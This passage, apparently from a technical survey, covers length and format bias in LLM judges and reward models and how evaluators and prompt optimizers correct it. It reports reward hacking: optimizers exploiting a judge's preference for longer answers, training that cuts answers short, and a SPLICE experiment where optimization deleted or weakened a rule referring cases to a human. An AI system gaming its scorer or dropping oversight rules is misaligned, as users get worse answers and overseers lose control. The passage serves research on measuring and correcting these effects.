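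LMSYS responded to the objection by proposing randomized trials of length and markdown. To test markdown, an experimenter could show some voters an answer with formatting and others the same text without it. Assigning the versions at random would keep better answers from being formatted more often. Length is harder to randomize because it is difficult to lengthen an answer without changing its content, as the padded pairs showed. Chen and colleagues extended the method in 2025, but their analysis was still observational.

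### When the voter is a model

Arena-Hard-Auto, the automated benchmark built on Arena-Hard's prompts, applies style control to an LLM judge's verdicts instead of human votes. The judge compares every candidate's answers with the same reference answers. The regression still uses differences in length and markdown, and the evaluator removes their estimated effects from the candidate's score.

The coefficients now describe the judge's preferences, which can differ from people's. Length mattered much more than markdown in Arena's votes, whereas most of Soumik's judges favored markdown more strongly than they favored padding. Those measures aren't directly comparable, but coefficients estimated from human votes could easily leave much of a judge's format bias in place. An evaluator who changes the judge should therefore re-estimate the coefficients.

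The purpose of the correction may also change when the judge is a model. A person's vote for a longer answer is a real preference, even if a hasty one. But a model's verdict matters only as evidence of what people would prefer, so an evaluator may want to remove only the part of its preference for length that people don't share. If the length coefficient were 0.40 for the judge and 0.25 for people on the same scale, the evaluator could deduct the difference, 0.15, and the corrected score would better predict human votes. Deducting the full 0.40 would instead estimate how the models compare at equal length.

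The kind of trial LMSYS proposed is also much easier to run with a language-model judge. An evaluator can show the judge thousands of answers, each with and without markdown, and measure the effect directly instead of inferring it from answers that differ in other ways. Human votes would still be needed to decide how much of that effect to remove.

### Matching lengths

An evaluator can avoid estimating the effect of length by comparing answers of about the same length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, AdapAlpaca, which adjusts how the win rate is measured.

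Hu and colleagues based the method on their analysis of what a win rate measures. They split it into desirability and information mass, of which only information mass depends on length. Desirability is how trustworthy an answer is, meaning whether it is correct, consistent and free of toxic content. Information mass is the amount of information the answer contains. In controlled experiments, they found that length influenced verdicts by changing the information mass.

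This agrees with the results of Zou and colleagues but is hard to reconcile with Soumik's finding that some judges preferred padded answers. Either those judges counted something in the padding as information, or length itself also affected their judgments.

AdapAlpaca compares each answer with a reference answer in the same length interval. If the intervals were 200 words wide, for example, it would compare a 450-word answer with a reference answer of 400 to 600 words.

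Matching avoids several weaknesses of regression. The evaluator doesn't have to choose between absolute and relative measures of length, assume that extra length helps every model equally, or predict how a model would do at a length it never uses. If a model always writes much more than the usual reference answer, matching compares it with longer references, whereas AlpacaEval's regression may be unable to separate the effect of its length from that of its quality. Developers should also gain little by cutting answers to a few characters, because those answers would lose to competent short ones.

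This requires more reference answers. With five intervals, AlpacaEval's 805 instructions would need 4,025. Some would be poor, since not every question suits every length. An 800-word answer to a question about Australia's capital needs a lot of padding, and a 50-word answer about tax law has to leave things out. A candidate could therefore do well by writing at lengths where the references are weak, and an optimizer might find those lengths.

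Win rates also become harder to compare. If one model writes briefly and another at length, their answers are compared with different references, so a win rate of 60 per cent may be easier for one to achieve than the other. The matching is also only approximate, since a 590-word answer could still be compared with a 410-word reference. Narrower length intervals would match lengths more closely but require even more references.

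Answers of the same length can contain different amounts of information, so a judge comparing them can still favor one that packs in invented details. The judges tested by Zou and colleagues often favored such answers.

Matching lengths also does nothing to discourage long answers. The padded egg answer would be compared with a reference of about the same length and might win half the time, just as the short answer might against a short reference. A search guided by this score would then not favor the short answer, even though most cooks would rather read it.

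## Length penalties in the search objective

Unlike length matching, a length penalty rewards shorter answers during optimization, because it lowers a candidate's score as its text grows. Whoever sets the objective has to choose how much the score drops for added length.

### Forms of the penalty

The simplest form is linear. It subtracts the same amount for every unit of length:

objective = score − w × length

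where w is the penalty weight. Shah, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *CROP*, use this form to choose between prompts, but the length they count is that of the answers the prompts produce.

A hard cap rejects any candidate above a fixed length and applies no penalty below it. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) test a cap on the prompt in *ESPO*. Caps are easy to understand, but they put no pressure on an optimizer to keep candidates shorter than the limit.

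A penalty above a threshold, T, leaves the first part of the text free and charges for the rest:

objective = score − w × max(0, length − T)

A penalty that applies only above a length threshold suits tasks that need a certain amount of explanation. CROP also uses a threshold in its written feedback, where a language model criticizes an answer for its length only if the answer exceeds the threshold.

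Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026), in *SPLICE*, measure growth relative to the starting length, and apply the penalty to the prompt:

objective = score − w × max(0, length / starting length − 1)

Doubling the prompt's length adds a penalty of w, whatever its original size, so the same weight can serve tasks with very different prompts. The drawback is that the penalty for an added sentence depends on how long the developer's first prompt happened to be. Adding 300 words incurs a penalty of w if the first prompt had 300 words and 10w if it had 30.

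WildBench, a 2024 benchmark built from real users' requests, uses a rule that accounts for answer length. An LLM judge decides whether one answer is much better than another, slightly better or about as good. A slight win becomes a tie if the winning answer is more than K characters longer, with K typically 500, while a clear win stands at any length. The rule is designed for a judge's verdicts, so it targets verbosity bias directly. But an optimizer could still make answers up to K characters longer than the competing ones without losing any slight wins, and the rule doesn't apply if padding convinces the judge that an answer is much better.

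Each of these formulas would work on either text, but only a penalty on the answer addresses verbosity bias.

### Choosing the weight

In the small selection model used earlier, the judge's score is quality plus 0.5 × length, with both in standard deviations. A linear penalty leaves

objective = quality + (0.5 − w) × length

With w = 0.5, the length terms cancel and best-of-16 selects for quality alone, so there is no drift. With w = 0.8, the objective is quality − 0.3 × length, which has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 1.044. The winners are then shorter than average:

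length gain = 1.766 × (−0.3) / 1.044 ≈ −0.51

If answers averaged 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, the average would fall to about 170. Quality would still rise by 1.69, compared with 1.77 at the ideal weight and 1.58 without a penalty. So in a single round of selection, a penalty that is somewhat too heavy does less harm than no penalty.

An error in the weight matters more over repeated rounds. If the spread of quality halves after each round, as in the earlier calculation, a weight of 0.8 shortens answers by 0.51, 0.91 and 1.36 standard deviations in the first three rounds. The average falls from 200 words to about 34. Well before that point, real answers would start to omit things readers need, and the decline would stop if the judge lowered their scores for the omissions.

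The calculation so far assumes that quality and length are unrelated. Suppose instead that they correlate at 0.3, because thorough answers tend to be longer. A developer might estimate the weight by regressing the judge's scores on length:

slope = covariance of score and length / variance of length = 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8

The slope includes the judge's bias, 0.5, and the 0.3 that longer answers earn by being better. The table gives the effect of one round of best-of-16 with each weight:

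| Penalty weight | Quality gain, length gain (no correlation) | Quality gain, length gain (correlation of 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58, 0.79 | 1.63, 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.77, 0 | 1.77, 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 1.69, −0.51 | 1.68, 0 |

When quality and length correlate, a weight equal to the slope keeps the average length constant, but it is too heavy for finding the best answers because it removes credit that longer answers deserve. A weight of 0.5 lets answers grow by about half a standard deviation, and all of that growth comes from choosing better ones. Programs also tend to keep growing in genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by selection. The usual remedy there, parsimony pressure, also subtracts a multiple of size from the score.

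The developer can't determine from scores and lengths alone how much of the 0.8 is bias, but could estimate it by padding a sample of answers and measuring how much the judge's score rises over the originals. That increase could then be used as the weight. The result would hold only for that judge and that kind of padding. A constant weight is also a rough fit if the judge's reward for extra length tails off, as AlpacaEval's tanh term assumes, because it would penalize the first extra words too little and later ones too much.

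### SPLICE's ratio penalty

SPLICE, a prompt optimizer from Amazon Web Services, divides a prompt into blocks, such as the role, approach, examples and output format. A language model criticizes how the prompt performed and proposes new versions of individual blocks, and the optimizer keeps the best few prompts for the next round.

Acharya and colleagues write the objective as F − λκ, where F is the average score on a scale from 0 to 1, κ is the prompt's proportional growth beyond its starting length, and λ is the weight. They prove a limit on how much the penalty can cost. Let x* be the best prompt without the penalty and x_λ the best with it. Since x_λ maximizes the penalized objective,

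F(x_λ) − λκ(x_λ) ≥ F(x*) − λκ(x*)

Growth is never negative, so rearranging gives

F(x*) − F(x_λ) ≤ λκ(x*)

If λ is 0.05 and the best unpenalized prompt is three times the starting length, then κ is 2 and the penalty lowers accuracy by at most 0.1, or ten percentage points.

The bound is less reassuring for short starting prompts. SPLICE's prompt for a mathematics competition began as two brief instructions. The optimized version has a detailed procedure, a list of pitfalls and five worked examples, and is more than ten times as long. At exactly ten times the length, κ would be 9, and with λ at 0.05 the bound would allow a loss of 45 points.

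Acharya and colleagues call the bound unfalsifiable, because it follows from the definitions and would hold for any non-negative penalty. It compares the best prompts that exist, which a search may not find. It also limits only the loss in whatever F measures. If F came from a judge with verbosity bias, a lower score might partly reflect an improvement for readers.

The penalty remains untested, because every benchmark result in the paper uses λ = 0, which switches it off. The researchers also did not measure how much prompts grow without it. They do report token counts for one set of reasoning tasks, and these show why penalizing prompt length could backfire. SPLICE's optimized prompt raised the input from 365 to 1,325 tokens per example, including the question, while the output fell from 350 tokens to 128. The output may have fallen partly because the other prompts ran inside a wrapper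 that asked for step-by-step reasoning. But the long prompt also tells the model to give the shortest correct answer to open-ended questions and to stop once it has answered, and a penalty on prompt length would favor removing such instructions.

Acharya and colleagues also describe two other optimizers that penalize length, both called CAPO. The 2025 CAPO subtracts a penalty for relative token length, much as SPLICE does. The 2026 CAPO treats brevity as a requirement and uses a primal–dual method. Such methods increase the penalty's weight while candidates violate the requirement and decrease it when they comply, so the developer chooses a target length and the search determines the weight.

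### A length rule inside the prompt

Instead of using a penalty, a developer could write a length limit into the prompt. One of SPLICE's experiments suggests how well such a rule would work with a judge that favours long answers. The model had to classify the sentiment of short review snippets, but the prompt told it to refer any snippet containing "film" or "movie" to a human instead. The score counted only correct classifications, so obeying the rule lost marks on the 26 per cent of examples it covered.

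When the optimizer could edit the rule, it reworded or deleted it in 98.2 per cent of the candidate prompts. Adding an instruction not to edit the rule lowered that to 72.8 per cent, but the final prompts still produced almost no referrals. Freezing the rule's text worked better, but the model still obeyed it less often, in 66.8 per cent of the relevant cases after optimization compared with 96.5 per cent before, apparently because changes elsewhere in the prompt had weakened it.

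The same would apply to a 200-word limit if every answer that followed it scored lower. The experiment covers one task, one model and three runs, so the percentages may not hold for other tasks or models. Still, it suggests that a developer who relies on a length rule should keep its wording fixed and continue measuring the length of the answers.

### A length cap on GEPA

ESPO, also from Amazon Web Services, is a rival to GEPA, the optimizer that rewrites prompts after reading transcripts of failures. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether ESPO's advantage came simply from its shorter prompts. They therefore ran a version of GEPA with an instruction to write compactly and a cap of 1.2 times the starting prompt's length. The comparison covers seven datasets, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 answering the questions:

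| Optimizer | Average prompt length, characters | Average accuracy | Accuracy on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 1,878 | 70.91% | 44.0% |
| GEPA with the cap | 1,171 | 71.00% | 39.8% |
| ESPO | 1,004 | 74.67% | 44.8% |

The capped version's prompts were 38 per cent shorter, and its average accuracy was practically the same. It did better on four datasets and worse on three. The largest change was a drop of 4.2 points on HotpotQA. Each figure comes from one run on 500 test questions and has a margin of error of about four points, so even that drop could be due to chance.

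Liu and colleagues conclude that length control alone does not improve GEPA, and suggest that the cap made it discard useful rules along with redundant ones. For someone who only wants cheaper prompts, though, the result is a success, because the cap removed more than a third of the text with no measurable loss in performance on most of the datasets.

It is unclear how strictly the length cap was applied. The starting prompt listed for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, has 57 characters, so a cap of 1.2 times that length should have allowed 68, but the capped prompt has 663. Several other datasets show the same mismatch. The researchers may have measured the ratio from a different prompt, or the optimizer may not have enforced the cap. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of asking for compact prompts than about the effect of the cap.

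ESPO has no explicit length penalty. It sorts all the errors on the training examples into a few patterns, then generates new prompts in four ways. One merges redundant rules without adding length, and another softens or removes rules that apply too often. To choose among the resulting prompts, ESPO resamples its 30 validation examples 20 times and keeps the prompt that wins most often. If prompts tie, it keeps the shortest.

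More careful selection may itself have shortened the prompts. On a dataset of tweets, selection by a single pass over the validation examples gave a 1,214-character prompt with 73.8 per cent accuracy, while selection with 20 resamples gave a 774-character prompt with 74.8 per cent accuracy. This result comes from one dataset, but it fits the idea that some prompt growth comes from accepting additions that only looked useful by chance.

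### CROP's penalty on answers

CROP extends TextGrad, an optimizer in which one language model criticizes an answer and another uses the criticism to revise the prompt. Shah and colleagues add a second criticism, about length. When an answer exceeds a length threshold, a model suggests how to shorten it, with instructions to cut filler, keep the essential calculations and reduce the length only gradually. The optimizer uses both criticisms together to rewrite the prompt.

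From the prompts this produces, CROP keeps the one with the highest value of

S = accuracy − λ × (average tokens / average tokens with ordinary step-by-step prompting)

Shah and colleagues tried λ values from 0.01 to 0.5 and chose 0.2, which gave the largest reduction in length without a statistically significant loss of accuracy on their validation set. At that weight, halving the length of the step-by-step answer offsets a ten-percentage-point loss in accuracy.

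They tested the method with Gemini 2.0 Flash on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column here applies the formula, with λ = 0.2, to their results:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Average tokens | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 95.3% | 198.4 | 0.75 |
| TextGrad | 95.5% | 185.5 | 0.77 |
| "Be concise" | 96.2% | about 120 | 0.84 |
| CROP | 93.4% | 50.0 | 0.88 |
| Answer only, no reasoning | 51.2% | 9.2 | 0.50 |

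CROP cut output by 74.8 per cent and lost 1.9 points of accuracy. It cut output by 80.6 per cent on an object-counting task and 66.5 per cent on a set of logic questions, with accuracy that Shah and colleagues describe as comparable. The optimized mathematics prompt calls for "chained calculations" without intermediate labels. The formula also correctly rejects the prompt that forbids reasoning, because nearly half of the short answers it produces are wrong.

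The choice of weight matters more for the comparison with "Be concise". That plain instruction was more accurate than CROP's prompt and already removed about 40 per cent of the tokens. By the formula, CROP's prompt is better only if λ is above about 0.08. A developer who gives less weight than that to saving tokens could use the plain instruction and skip the search.

The TextGrad result also casts some doubt on Shah and colleagues' premise that optimizing for accuracy alone makes answers longer. TextGrad's answers here were slightly shorter than those from step-by-step prompting.

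These experiments provide little evidence about length penalties combined with an LLM judge. Shah and colleagues scored answers by exact match, and Liu and colleagues used accuracy or exact match on six of their seven datasets. Scoring against known answers discourages excessive shortening, because cutting a necessary calculation causes mistakes that lower the score. It also doesn't favour long text. With a judge that does, part of the penalty would offset that bias, so a penalty weight tuned on exact match could be too small to shorten anything.

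### Length control in preference training

Several methods from 2024 build length control into training on preferences. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a linear penalty on the answer's length. Direct preference optimization needs no separate reward model, so the penalty appears in the comparison between the preferred and the rejected answer:

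margin = β × (r_preferred − r_rejected) + α × (length_preferred − length_rejected)

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's current probability and its probability when training began, β is a scaling constant and α is the penalty weight. Training increases the margin. If the preferred answer is longer, the length term already supplies part of the margin, so the model's probabilities need to change less; they need to change more if it is shorter. The model therefore learns less from preferences that length could explain.

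SimPO, introduced by Meng, Xia and Chen in 2024, divides by length instead of subtracting it. Its reward for an answer y is

reward = (β / length of y) × log probability of y

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its size depends heavily on length. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives a per-token average, which makes long and short answers comparable. But this adjusts only the model's score. If the people or judges who chose the preferred answers favoured long ones, the training data still contain that preference and the model can still learn it.

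In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model writes several answers to each instruction, scores them itself and trains on the results, so any verbosity bias in its judgments can feed back into its writing. To counter this, the researchers take the answers with scores in a band near the top and use the shortest as the preferred one. If scores ran from 2 to 5 and the band covered the top fifth of that range, the shortest answer scoring at least 4.4 would be preferred. Much like WildBench's tie-break, this treats small differences in score as too uncertain to justify extra length. A narrow band leaves most of the bias in place, but widening it can mean preferring a short answer that is noticeably worse.

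### When training makes answers too short

Training can also shorten answers without any length penalty. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, observed this in models that answer questions about images. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates a group of answers to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. They used a rule to score answers that could be checked as right or wrong, and scored open-ended answers with a reward model or by similarity to a reference answer.

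As training went on, the accuracy reward rose and the answers got steadily shorter. Gulhane and Indurthi report that the short answers were often incomplete and that brevity frequently made them less correct, which they describe as reward hacking. The experiment doesn't establish the cause, but the rule-based part of the reward, such as exact matching, doesn't penalize cutting an explanation.

Their remedy is a penalty for being too short, which applies only to wrong answers:

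penalty = −min(max(0, ℓ_min − ℓ), P_max)

where ℓ is the length of the wrong answer, ℓ_min is the length of the shortest correct answer in the same group, and P_max limits the size of the penalty. Suppose a group has correct answers of 120 and 180 tokens and wrong ones of 50 and 150. The 50-token answer is 70 tokens below the shortest correct one, so it loses 70 or P_max, whichever is smaller. The other three lose nothing. Training then compares each answer's total reward with the group's average, so the short wrong answer becomes less probable.

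With this penalty, answer length stabilized while the accuracy reward continued to improve. The smaller of the two models improved by 9.5 per cent on average across general and mathematical benchmarks, but that gain came from all the rewards combined, including one for following the required format.

The rule has an advantage over a general bonus for length because it does not penalize correct answers for being brief. It also gives no incentive to make a wrong answer longer than the shortest correct one, although a model could pad wrong answers up to that length. If every answer in the group is wrong, no correct answer sets a minimum length, so the rule has no effect.

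Using the same rule with an LLM judge would be riskier. For open-ended questions, Gulhane and Indurthi treat an answer as correct if it scores above a threshold. A judge with verbosity bias would score some good, brief answers below it. The rule would then count those answers as wrong and penalize them a second time for being short.

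## Scorers adjusted or trained to ignore length

With a length penalty, the developer decides how much each extra word lowers the score. Another approach is to estimate how much the scorer adds for length and subtract that amount. Three methods from 2023 and 2024 did this, mainly for reward models, and several newer ones build on them.

### Subtracting the score expected at each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a score as the sum of two parts:

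score = quality + bonus for length

They estimate the bonus from answers that the model has already scored, so they need no human labels and no retraining. For each answer, the procedure is:

1. Find the scored answers closest to it in length, by default a third of the dataset.
2. Weight them so that the closest count most.
3. Fit a straight line to their scores and read off the score expected at this answer's length.
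4. Reduce the weight of answers whose scores lie far from the line, and fit again. Repeat this a few times.
5. Subtract the expected score from the actual one.

Suppose a 400-word answer scores 4.1 and a 150-word answer to the same question scores 3.4. If answers of about 400 words typically score 3.8 and those of about 150 words 2.6, subtracting these typical scores gives calibrated scores of 0.3 and 0.8, so the shorter answer ranks higher. The method fits a separate line at each length, so the estimated bonus for length can rise steeply at first and then level off, which a fixed penalty per word can't reproduce. But it assumes that long answers are no better on average than short ones, so like a penalty weight taken from the slope, it can remove credit for useful detail.

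Huang and colleagues tested calibration on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Across 33 reward models, it raised the benchmark score by an average of 2.93 points, or 3.11 when they applied a fixed length penalty first. The worst result was a loss of about one point. Calibrating for markdown instead of length raised the score by 1.86 points, and calibrating for both raised it by 2.58, less than calibrating for length alone.

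Always choosing the shorter answer is right 60 per cent of the time on RewardBench, so the benchmark overstates the benefit of any correction that favours short answers. The best results came from overcorrecting, by subtracting 1.4 times the estimated length bonus. Some of the gain therefore probably reflects the benchmark's tilt towards short answers.

The rankings are better evidence. Huang and colleagues used eight reward models with strong length bias to rank 184 chatbots by their AlpacaEval answers. Calibration generally brought these rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's, about as effectively as AlpacaEval's regression. Calibrated scores were also harder to influence by prompting chatbots to be concise or verbose. Their length gameability was between 9.0 and 11.8 per cent, compared with 9.5 to 18.3 per cent for AlpacaEval's regression and 12.1 to 37.8 per cent for a fixed penalty. The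 penalty did badly partly because reward models use different scales, so a deduction that suits one model can be negligible for another.

The method also works on an LLM judge's verdicts. The log-odds that the judge prefers the candidate serve as the difference in score between the two answers. The evaluator estimates how this changes with the difference in length and subtracts the estimated effect of length. With GPT-4 as the judge, the calibrated ranking agreed with Chatbot Arena about as well as the LC win rate did. Calibration doesn't require knowing which model wrote an answer or which instruction it belongs to, so it can be used inside an optimization loop, where AlpacaEval's regression would be awkward to use.

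### Separate outputs for length and quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a reward model to separate length from quality in the first place. A reward model normally ends in a single output, or head, that turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. ODIN has one head for quality and another for length. Training adjusts the model so that the sum of the two is higher for the answer people preferred, while also minimizing

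|correlation of quality score and length| − correlation of length score and length

This reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads orthogonal so that they rely on different features. The length head is meant to capture the part of people's choices that length can explain. The developer then discards the length head and trains the chatbot on the quality score alone.

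On the test data, ODIN cut Kendall's rank correlation between score and length from 0.422 to 0.008, and accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent. But the quality head was right in 82.4 per cent of cases when people preferred the longer answer and 45.4 per cent when they preferred the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 66 per cent of the pairs, so these figures imply that the quality head chose it in about 73 per cent. The ordinary reward model chose it in about 78 per cent.

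A scorer's scores can have almost no correlation with length across many questions even if it favours the longer of two answers to the same question. This can happen when hard questions get long answers with low scores, which offset the preference for length within each question. *One Bias After Another* points out that corrections targeting a pooled statistic may not carry over to best-of-n, which compares only answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues' calibration has the same weakness.

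GPT-4 preferred the answers of chatbots trained with ODIN to those of chatbots trained with an ordinary reward model at most answer lengths, even when the ordinary training included length penalties and other safeguards. In a small study with eight students, the raters also preferred the ODIN chatbots' answers when the average lengths were similar.

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that separates length from quality without measuring length. It trains two reward models together and multiplies their outputs, which is known as a product of experts. The main model has seven billion parameters. The other has only 560 million and receives inputs blurred with random noise, so it should learn little beyond crude patterns such as length. The developer discards the small model after training, as with ODIN's length head. In one experiment, training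 with an ordinary reward model increased the length of a chatbot's answers from 513 to 689, while this method increased it only to 586. Human raters gave this method a win rate of 57.5 per cent over ordinary training. But the main model's scores still correlated with length. In the best of three cases, the correlation was 0.24, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary reward model. Shen and colleagues say that the method may not remove the bias completely.

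### Reward models since 2025

Later work drops the assumption that score rises linearly with length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) first train an ordinary reward model, then a small network that predicts its scores from length alone. They then continue training the reward model to match human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so the network's predictions stay current as the reward model changes.

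In the fitted curve, reward rises almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and sometimes falls slightly. This supports the diminishing returns built into AlpacaEval's tanh term. The table compares the method, FiMi-RM, with earlier ones for reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns describe the answers each reward model selected by best-of-8.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the longer answer is right | Accuracy when the shorter answer is right | LC win rate | Average length, characters |
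|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 638 |
| With a fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 620 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 512 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 543 |

FiMi-RM reduces the accuracy gap from 23.8 to 7.9 percentage points, with almost no change in overall accuracy. By the same calculation, it scores the longer answer higher in about 57 per cent of the pairs, close to the 58 per cent in which people preferred the longer answer. But its lead over ODIN on the LC win rate is small, and the answers selected using ODIN were shorter.

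*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) replaces each answer's length with a label for whether the preferred answer in a pair is longer or shorter. The label compares answers to the same prompt, a comparison that a pooled correlation can miss. The paper applies the same method to format and to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts a trained reward model during scoring. It covers length and other features, including the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold markers.

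*One Bias After Another* also changes a finished reward model. The researchers averaged its internal activations over verbose correct answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as a direction that represents length. If p is that direction, scaled to length one, and h is the activation for a new answer, they replace h with

h − (p · h) p

which removes the part of the activation that lies along p. This weakened both the older DeBERTa model's preference for verbose answers and the newer models' preference for concise ones. The researchers trace the newer models' preference to training data that their developers had curated to remove verbosity bias. Over-correction is therefore already a practical problem in leading reward models.

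### Changing what the judge reads

Users of a commercial LLM judge usually can't retrain it or edit its activations, but they can change its prompt. Telling the judge to ignore length is the simplest option, but the warning that Yin and colleagues tested barely helped, and Soumik's combined prompt did not generally reduce verbosity bias. Such an instruction also doesn't specify how much to deduct, so a judge might apply it too weakly, too strongly or unevenly. Developers who want to rely on one should test the judge on padded pairs, with and without the instruction.

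An evaluator can also rewrite both answers into a common format before judging, for example with a short program that deletes headings, bullets and bold markers. Soumik's markdown pairs had the same content, so stripping the formatting would have left the judges with two nearly identical texts and little to base a preference on, though this is an inference and not a measured result. Stripping the formatting wouldn't help with length, and it would damage answers that need a table or a numbered procedure.

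Equalizing lengths requires a language model to rewrite the answers, and the model may correct a mistake or drop a necessary detail. The judge would then score the rewriter's work as well as the candidate's. Equal lengths also don't remove every related bias. When Zou and colleagues padded the shorter answers, most of the preference for informative answers remained. Before adopting a rewriting step, an evaluator should check whether the judge agrees with people more often on the rewritten answers than on the originals.

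### When optimization changes the texts

Calibration, ODIN and the product of experts all learn the link between score and length from one set of texts, but the link may differ in the texts an optimizer then produces. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem. Strong optimization pushes a model towards kinds of output that were rare in the scorer's training data, and superficial features can dominate the scores of those outputs.

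A length correction tends to look successful on the texts used to fit it. If a regression removes the linear effect of length from a set of scores, the corrected scores have no linear correlation with length in that set, though they may still have one in other texts. Huang and colleagues report that calibration lowered the average strength of the correlation on RewardBench from 0.293 to 0.023, but they measured it on the same answers they used to fit the calibration.

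Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no score computed only on the original texts can distinguish a successful correction from one that makes the optimized model worse, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They examined 30 published methods for reducing bias, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that the method makes the optimized model worse. They recommend testing a correction under best-of-n or training, with at least two starting models, and measuring the resulting answers.

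A small example shows how a correction can fail in either direction. Suppose ordinary answers average 200 words, and a regression on them finds that the scorer adds 0.2 points per 100 extra words. After optimization, answers average 800 words, so the correction deducts 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 points. The bonus left over is:

under-correction: 6 × 0.3 − 1.2 = +0.6

over-correction: 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.0

In the first line, the scorer's actual bonus for the new texts is 0.3 points per 100 words. This could happen if long ordinary answers often ramble, which lowers their scores and hides part of the scorer's preference for length, while the optimizer's padding reads more smoothly. In the second line, the scorer stops rewarding length at 300 words, much as Zhao and colleagues' curve levels off, so the actual bonus is only 0.2.

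When a search is already drifting towards longer answers, under-correction is more dangerous than over-correction because longer answers keep gaining score. The over-correction in the example would push answers back towards the lengths at which the slope was accurate, though it would also penalize answers to a question that needed 800 words.

Local regression can fit a curve that levels off, but only at lengths where it has data. The simpler version of Huang and colleagues' method averages the scores of answers of similar length, and it leaves a pair uncorrected if there are fewer than ten such answers. An answer far longer than any in the dataset would therefore keep its whole length bonus.

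Huang and colleagues tested calibration in training. They sampled five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions, calibrated the reward model's scores, and used the best and worst answers for direct preference optimization. Compared with training on uncalibrated scores, this raised the length-controlled win rate by 6.8 to 9.6 points and shortened answers by 15 to 24 per cent across four combinations of chatbot and reward model. But they sampled all the answers before training began, so the calibration was fitted on the same answers that training used. A loop that samples new answers after every update would not have this advantage.

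### Refitting during a run

The obvious remedy is to re-estimate the correction as the texts change. *ODIN* notes, in discussing length penalties, that the covariance between reward and length can keep shifting throughout training. Zhao and colleagues' alternating procedure doesn't account for changing texts, because it re-estimates the curve as the reward model changes but uses the same preference data throughout.

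Post-hoc calibration takes very little computation. Huang and colleagues calibrated 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor, and a few hundred scores were enough for a useful correction. An optimizer already has the data, since it has to score its candidates anyway. Refitting a trained scorer such as ODIN takes much more work because people have to compare the new answers.

The new answers also need to vary in length. After several rounds they may all be long, the same problem AlpacaEval's regression has with consistently verbose models. The developer could keep some earlier answers in the dataset or, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed for AlpacaEval, prompt the current model for shorter ones.

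Refitting also changes the scale. Calibration compares each answer's score with the average for answers of its length, and that average changes with the dataset, so a prompt's score of 0.4 in the first round may not be comparable with another's 0.5 in the fifth. The optimizer should therefore store the raw scores and use the latest fit to recalculate the calibrated scores of all surviving candidates before deciding which to keep.

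Even a fresh fit can't separate bias from deserved credit for detail, so the developer should also take a sample of the current answers and repeat the padding test suggested for setting penalty weights. If the padded versions still score higher after calibration, the correction is too small for these answers, and if they score much lower, it is probably too large.

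## What happens when search continues against a corrected score

A correction that passes the padding test today may fail after another twenty rounds of search, because the optimizer keeps whatever the corrected score overrates. Answers may still gain from effects of length that the correction missed. The optimizer may find outputs that score well only because of the correction. Or length may stop growing while something the correction doesn't cover, such as formatting, grows instead. In all these cases the corrected score rises without a matching gain for readers, so detecting the problem requires more than the score.

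### Length gains that survive the correction

A length-controlled (LC) win rate still depends on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits, then moved its LC win rate between 23 and 29 per cent by changing only the limit. With no limit the trained model scored 26.5 per cent, so an optimizer that could change only the word limit might have gained about 2.5 points. By comparison, the training itself raised the score by only 3.6 points, from 22.9 per cent.

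Part of that range may reflect real quality, since a tight limit forces a model to leave things out. The researchers also chose the limits themselves and ran no search, so the result doesn't show how far repeated selection would push the score.

The small selection model gives some idea. Suppose a correction removes 80 per cent of the judge's length bias, roughly what AlpacaEval's regression achieved for GPT-4 Turbo. The corrected score is then quality + 0.1 × length instead of quality + 0.5 × length. If the spread of quality again halves after each round of best-of-16, the total length gains, in standard deviations, are:

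| Round | Full bias (0.5) | Remaining bias (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 3.62 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 7.08 | 3.78 |
| 6 | 8.85 | 5.46 |

The correction works well at first, but by the sixth round answers are growing almost as fast as they would without it, because even a weak preference can decide between equally good candidates. In this model, removing four-fifths of the bias delays the drift by about two rounds. Random variation in a real judge's verdicts would slow the drift with or without the correction, but would slow it more with the correction.

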